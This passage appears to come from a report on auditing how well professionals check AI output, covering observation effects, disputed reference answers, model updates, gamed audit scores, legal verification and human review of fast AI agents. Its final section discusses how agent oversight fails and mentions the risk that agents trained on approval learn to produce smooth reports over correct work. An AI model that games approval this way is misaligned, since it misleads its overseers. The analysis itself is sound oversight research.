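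Hospitals have met this problem when measuring whether staff clean their hands. According to *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, studies before 2009 found compliance 7 to 16 percentage points higher when staff knew they were being observed. Later studies found gaps of 30 to 34 points. In one hospital study, electronic dispensers recorded 21 uses an hour under observation and 8 without it. The 2022 *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation*, a US guideline on hand hygiene, advises against using open observation to measure how often staff clean their hands in routine care.

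Knowing about the test probably distorts the record of checking more than the catch rate. Opening the drug chart is easy, so a pharmacist who knows about the test can do it for every draft, but she still needs skill to find the error. An audit could therefore make blind trust look rare while showing fairly accurately which errors pharmacists can find.

Comparing the test with earlier logs can show how much the test changed behaviour. If pharmacists opened the latest blood results for 80% of drafts during the test and 35% in the month before, the test results don't reflect how they usually work. Unannounced probes over several months help, because few people can keep up the extra checking for that long. But staff who know about the probes may still check more than they otherwise would. Covert observation is also biased if staff notice the observer or if the observer visits some shifts more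 than others.

Awareness also complicates the mammography result, because the radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients, so the true effect of rarity would be larger than it looked. The hand-hygiene studies suggest the opposite is possible. The radiologists' error rates fit either view. By the formulas for d′ and c, they were more reluctant to report cancer in ordinary work than in the experiment, as the rarity explanation predicts, but their d′ was also lower (about 1.4, compared with 1.8). With only 50 cancers, the difference in d′ could be due to chance.

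*Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* suggests using unannounced actors who pose as patients, but also notes that there is limited empirical evidence that being observed changes behavior. An auditor would have to measure this effect in a test of blind trust to know how large it is there.

### Experts may dispute the reference answer

People can disagree about what counts as a missed cancer, even though a biopsy can confirm the disease. Evans and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers re-examined the earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with cancer. The share they judged to be missed cancers ranged from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether they knew about the later diagnosis. The problem is worse in law, where the correct answer can depend on the jurisdiction, the existing doctrine and the client's strategy, as Williams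 (2026) observes in *From Process to Evidence*.

Disputed answers usually make experts look too trusting. If a fifth of a test's "errors" are defensible, and experts accept all of these but catch 75% of the real errors, their measured catch rate will be 60% (0.8 × 75%).

The auditor can find disputed cases by asking several experts to answer each case separately, without seeing the reference answer. If two out of seven choose the answer that the auditor has labelled wrong, the label is doubtful. The auditor can then drop the case, or score the test with each defensible answer key and report the range of scores. If the auditor drops the disputed cases, the remaining errors will be clear-cut, such as a wrong threshold, and the auditor will learn little about judgements such as whether a frail patient can manage injections at home.

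For tasks with no agreed answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at outcomes, such as whether the user achieved her goal, days or weeks later if necessary. This avoids having to agree on the right answer, but outcomes also depend on luck, since a solicitor who checks everything and gives sound advice can still lose the case.

### Written cases leave out the rest of the job

A one-page case can bias the result in either direction. A ward doctor who has looked after a patient for a week may remember her penicillin allergy and notice at once that the letter omits it, while a doctor reading about a fictional patient would have to find it in the record. But the ward doctor may also have 20 letters left at the end of a shift and check each one less carefully. Williams also warns that results from clean text don't carry over to a 500-page scanned record.

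The auditor can use the ordinary logs to see whether doctors open fewer sources late in a shift or when the queue is long. If they do, a test with one case at a time will probably overstate how often doctors check answers on the ward. Giving doctors full records, a realistic queue and a few interruptions makes the test more like ward work, but it also means fewer cases and results that are harder to compare.

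Long conversations are harder to reproduce. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the model's material a person adopts at each turn, and whether early suggestions anchor later decisions. An auditor could randomly give half the lawyers a sound first reply and the other half a wrong one, then let everyone continue with the live model. The difference between the two groups' final answers would measure the total effect of that first reply. It wouldn't identify the point where a lawyer should have checked, since a long conversation may not have such a point.

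### Results go out of date

A company can update a model without changing its name, and Williams cites research showing that performance is often unstable even within a named version. A correct answer can also become wrong without any change to the model, such as when a court overrules a case the answer relies on.

When a model improves, an old catch rate can be too high, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. That doesn't mean patients are worse off. Suppose the doctors' catch rate falls from 60% to 30% after an update:

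| | Wrong answers in 1,000 | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the update** | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| **After a small improvement** | 15 | 30% | 10.5 |
| **After a large improvement** | 5 | 30% | 3.5 |

With the large improvement, the letters would be safer even if the doctors caught no errors. The hospital has to measure the model's error rate again as well as the doctors' behaviour.

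Anthis and colleagues cite two experiments in which people judged a model less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. If an update removes the easy mistakes first, users may lose a useful warning and start to trust the model on hard questions too. This is a guess, since the bids in Anthis and colleagues' own experiment showed no clear difference between the two kinds of failure.

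A small repeat test after each update can detect the change. Some probes should stay the same, to show whether the doctors have changed, and others should copy errors that the new version makes. Williams mentions a proposal to rerun legal benchmarks every quarter. An audit report could similarly have an expiry date, though a major update may arrive before that date.

### Scores with consequences

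In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting known errors to monitor reviewers. They warn, however, that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

Reviewers can most easily improve their scores by rejecting more answers. A reviewer might catch 60% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct answers. If she raised her catch rate to 80% by rejecting more, then in 1,000 answers with 20 errors she would catch four more errors but send back about 90 more correct answers. The hospital's limit on wrong changes would reveal this.

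Reviewers can also learn to recognise the planted errors. At airports where a low hit rate leads to compulsory retraining, screeners can resume work only after passing another test, so they have a strong reason to learn what the fictional threats look like. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* cites an ethnographic study in which screeners recognised some of them because they looked artificial. In a hospital, the warning sign would be that reviewers catch more planted errors while a second doctor, checking a sample of signed letters, finds as many of the model's own errors as before. This can happen without anyone cheating, since Becker and colleagues' students improved most at finding the letter they had practised, with no penalty for missing the other.

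Logs are even easier to game. If the hospital counts how often a doctor opens the drug chart, she can open it in another window and never read it. Using only team scores, without penalties, weakens the incentive to do this. But a hospital that never acts on a low score has little reason to run the audit, so some incentive will remain.

### Careful checking and reliable answers

Even if an audit avoids all these problems and finds that a firm's lawyers check what they are supposed to, the firm still wouldn't know whether its documents were right. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, makes this argument about the legal system as a whole. He examined the rules, ethics opinions and training materials on AI that apply in the state's courts. Under this guidance, lawyers should understand a tool's limits, verify its output in proportion to the task and review a document before signing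 it. To do this well, a lawyer would need to know how often the tool fails at that task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Williams finds that this evidence doesn't exist, and that institutions fill the gap with policies, training and compulsory review.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a law firm had a written policy that required independent verification of AI output. One of its lawyers filed documents with made-up material anyway, and the court ordered the lawyer to take courses on AI tools. Williams argues that the policy required verification but didn't specify how much the tool and the task needed. The case only weakly supports this, because looking up each citation would have been enough. His argument is stronger for omissions. If a draft leaves out the controlling authority, the text gives no sign of the gap, and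 the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research.

He contrasts this with document review in litigation, where each side must hand over the relevant documents from a collection that may be enormous. Software can sort the collection, which lawyers call technology-assisted review. Experts label a sample by hand and compare their labels with the software's choices. If the sample has 200 relevant documents and the software found 160 of them, its recall is 80%. Courts have accepted the method for over a decade based on such measurements.

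Williams gives three reasons why the same approach fails for generated text:

- Document review sorts a fixed collection, while each generated document is unique, so there is no population to sample from.
- An expert can label a document cheaply, but checking a brief may take as long as writing it.
- A 5% miss rate may be acceptable in document review, whereas one invented case in a brief is a failure.

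The first reason goes too far, because every patient is also unique and hospitals still measure how often they give the wrong drug. A firm could draw 300 briefs from last year's work and count the misdescribed cases per 100 citations. A lawyer couldn't use that rate to determine whether today's brief is right, just as she can't use a recall of 80% to identify which relevant documents the software missed. Williams himself asks for failure rates by task, which somebody would have to estimate from samples like these.

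The firm can partly address the third reason by changing what it counts, for example to the share of filings with at least one invented case. The second reason is the most serious, because good reference answers for legal arguments are expensive and a firm could afford to redo the research for only a small share of its briefs.

Evidence of process is also useful. Williams reports that a New York judge concluded that draft histories, metadata and prompt logs are the only evidence courts currently have. When a court asks whether one lawyer was careless with one filing, it needs a record of what she did. The record becomes misleading when the firm presents it as proof that its briefs are accurate.

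### Agents that work faster than people can review

The tests covered so far mostly give a person one answer and time to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this kind of review fails with AI agents, which produce plans, tool calls and progress reports faster than anyone can examine them. If an agent takes 300 actions in an hour and a person needs a minute to judge each one, reviewing that work takes five hours. Users who are repeatedly asked for permission also develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve.

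This argument holds even if nobody is careless. If a developer has no time to read an agent's 200th action, approving it unread isn't blind trust. Even if she caught most errors in single answers, that would be almost no evidence of how well she oversees the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues also claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators of automated systems lose the skills they will need if the automation fails. If they are right, an audit might pass a team whose ability to find errors is already declining. Their evidence about current AI is thinner. It includes developers' accounts of their own boredom and an early study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures how many faults a reviewer misses after a year of overseeing agents.

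Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend that the agent stop for review only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. They also recommend automatic checks and reviewing related changes in one batch. If only six of the 300 actions are hard to undo, the review takes six minutes. This answers the objection about volume, provided that the rules pick out the right six. Such a selection can go badly wrong. In one configuration, Yorke's confidence filter sent reviewers fewer than 1% of the outputs and missed most of the errors. Steps that each look harmless can also be harmful together.

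Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but answer that users rarely study the details and that explanations can be wrong or make people too trusting. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that judging a web page is easier than authorising a chain of actions while it is still running. People might still learn the harder task, and only studies that follow the same reviewers for months or years could settle whether they do.

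The last objection is that better-trained agents will make human review unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that safety rules require oversight now, and that developers often train models on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for smooth reports instead of correct work. They present this as a risk but have not measured it.

An auditor can still test the oversight of agents, but only by planting a fault in a complete run and recording whether the automatic checks, the stopping rules or the reviewer caught it. Each run may take hours and yield only one result. Showing a miss rate below 2%, for which the hospital needed 150 planted errors, would then require 150 runs.
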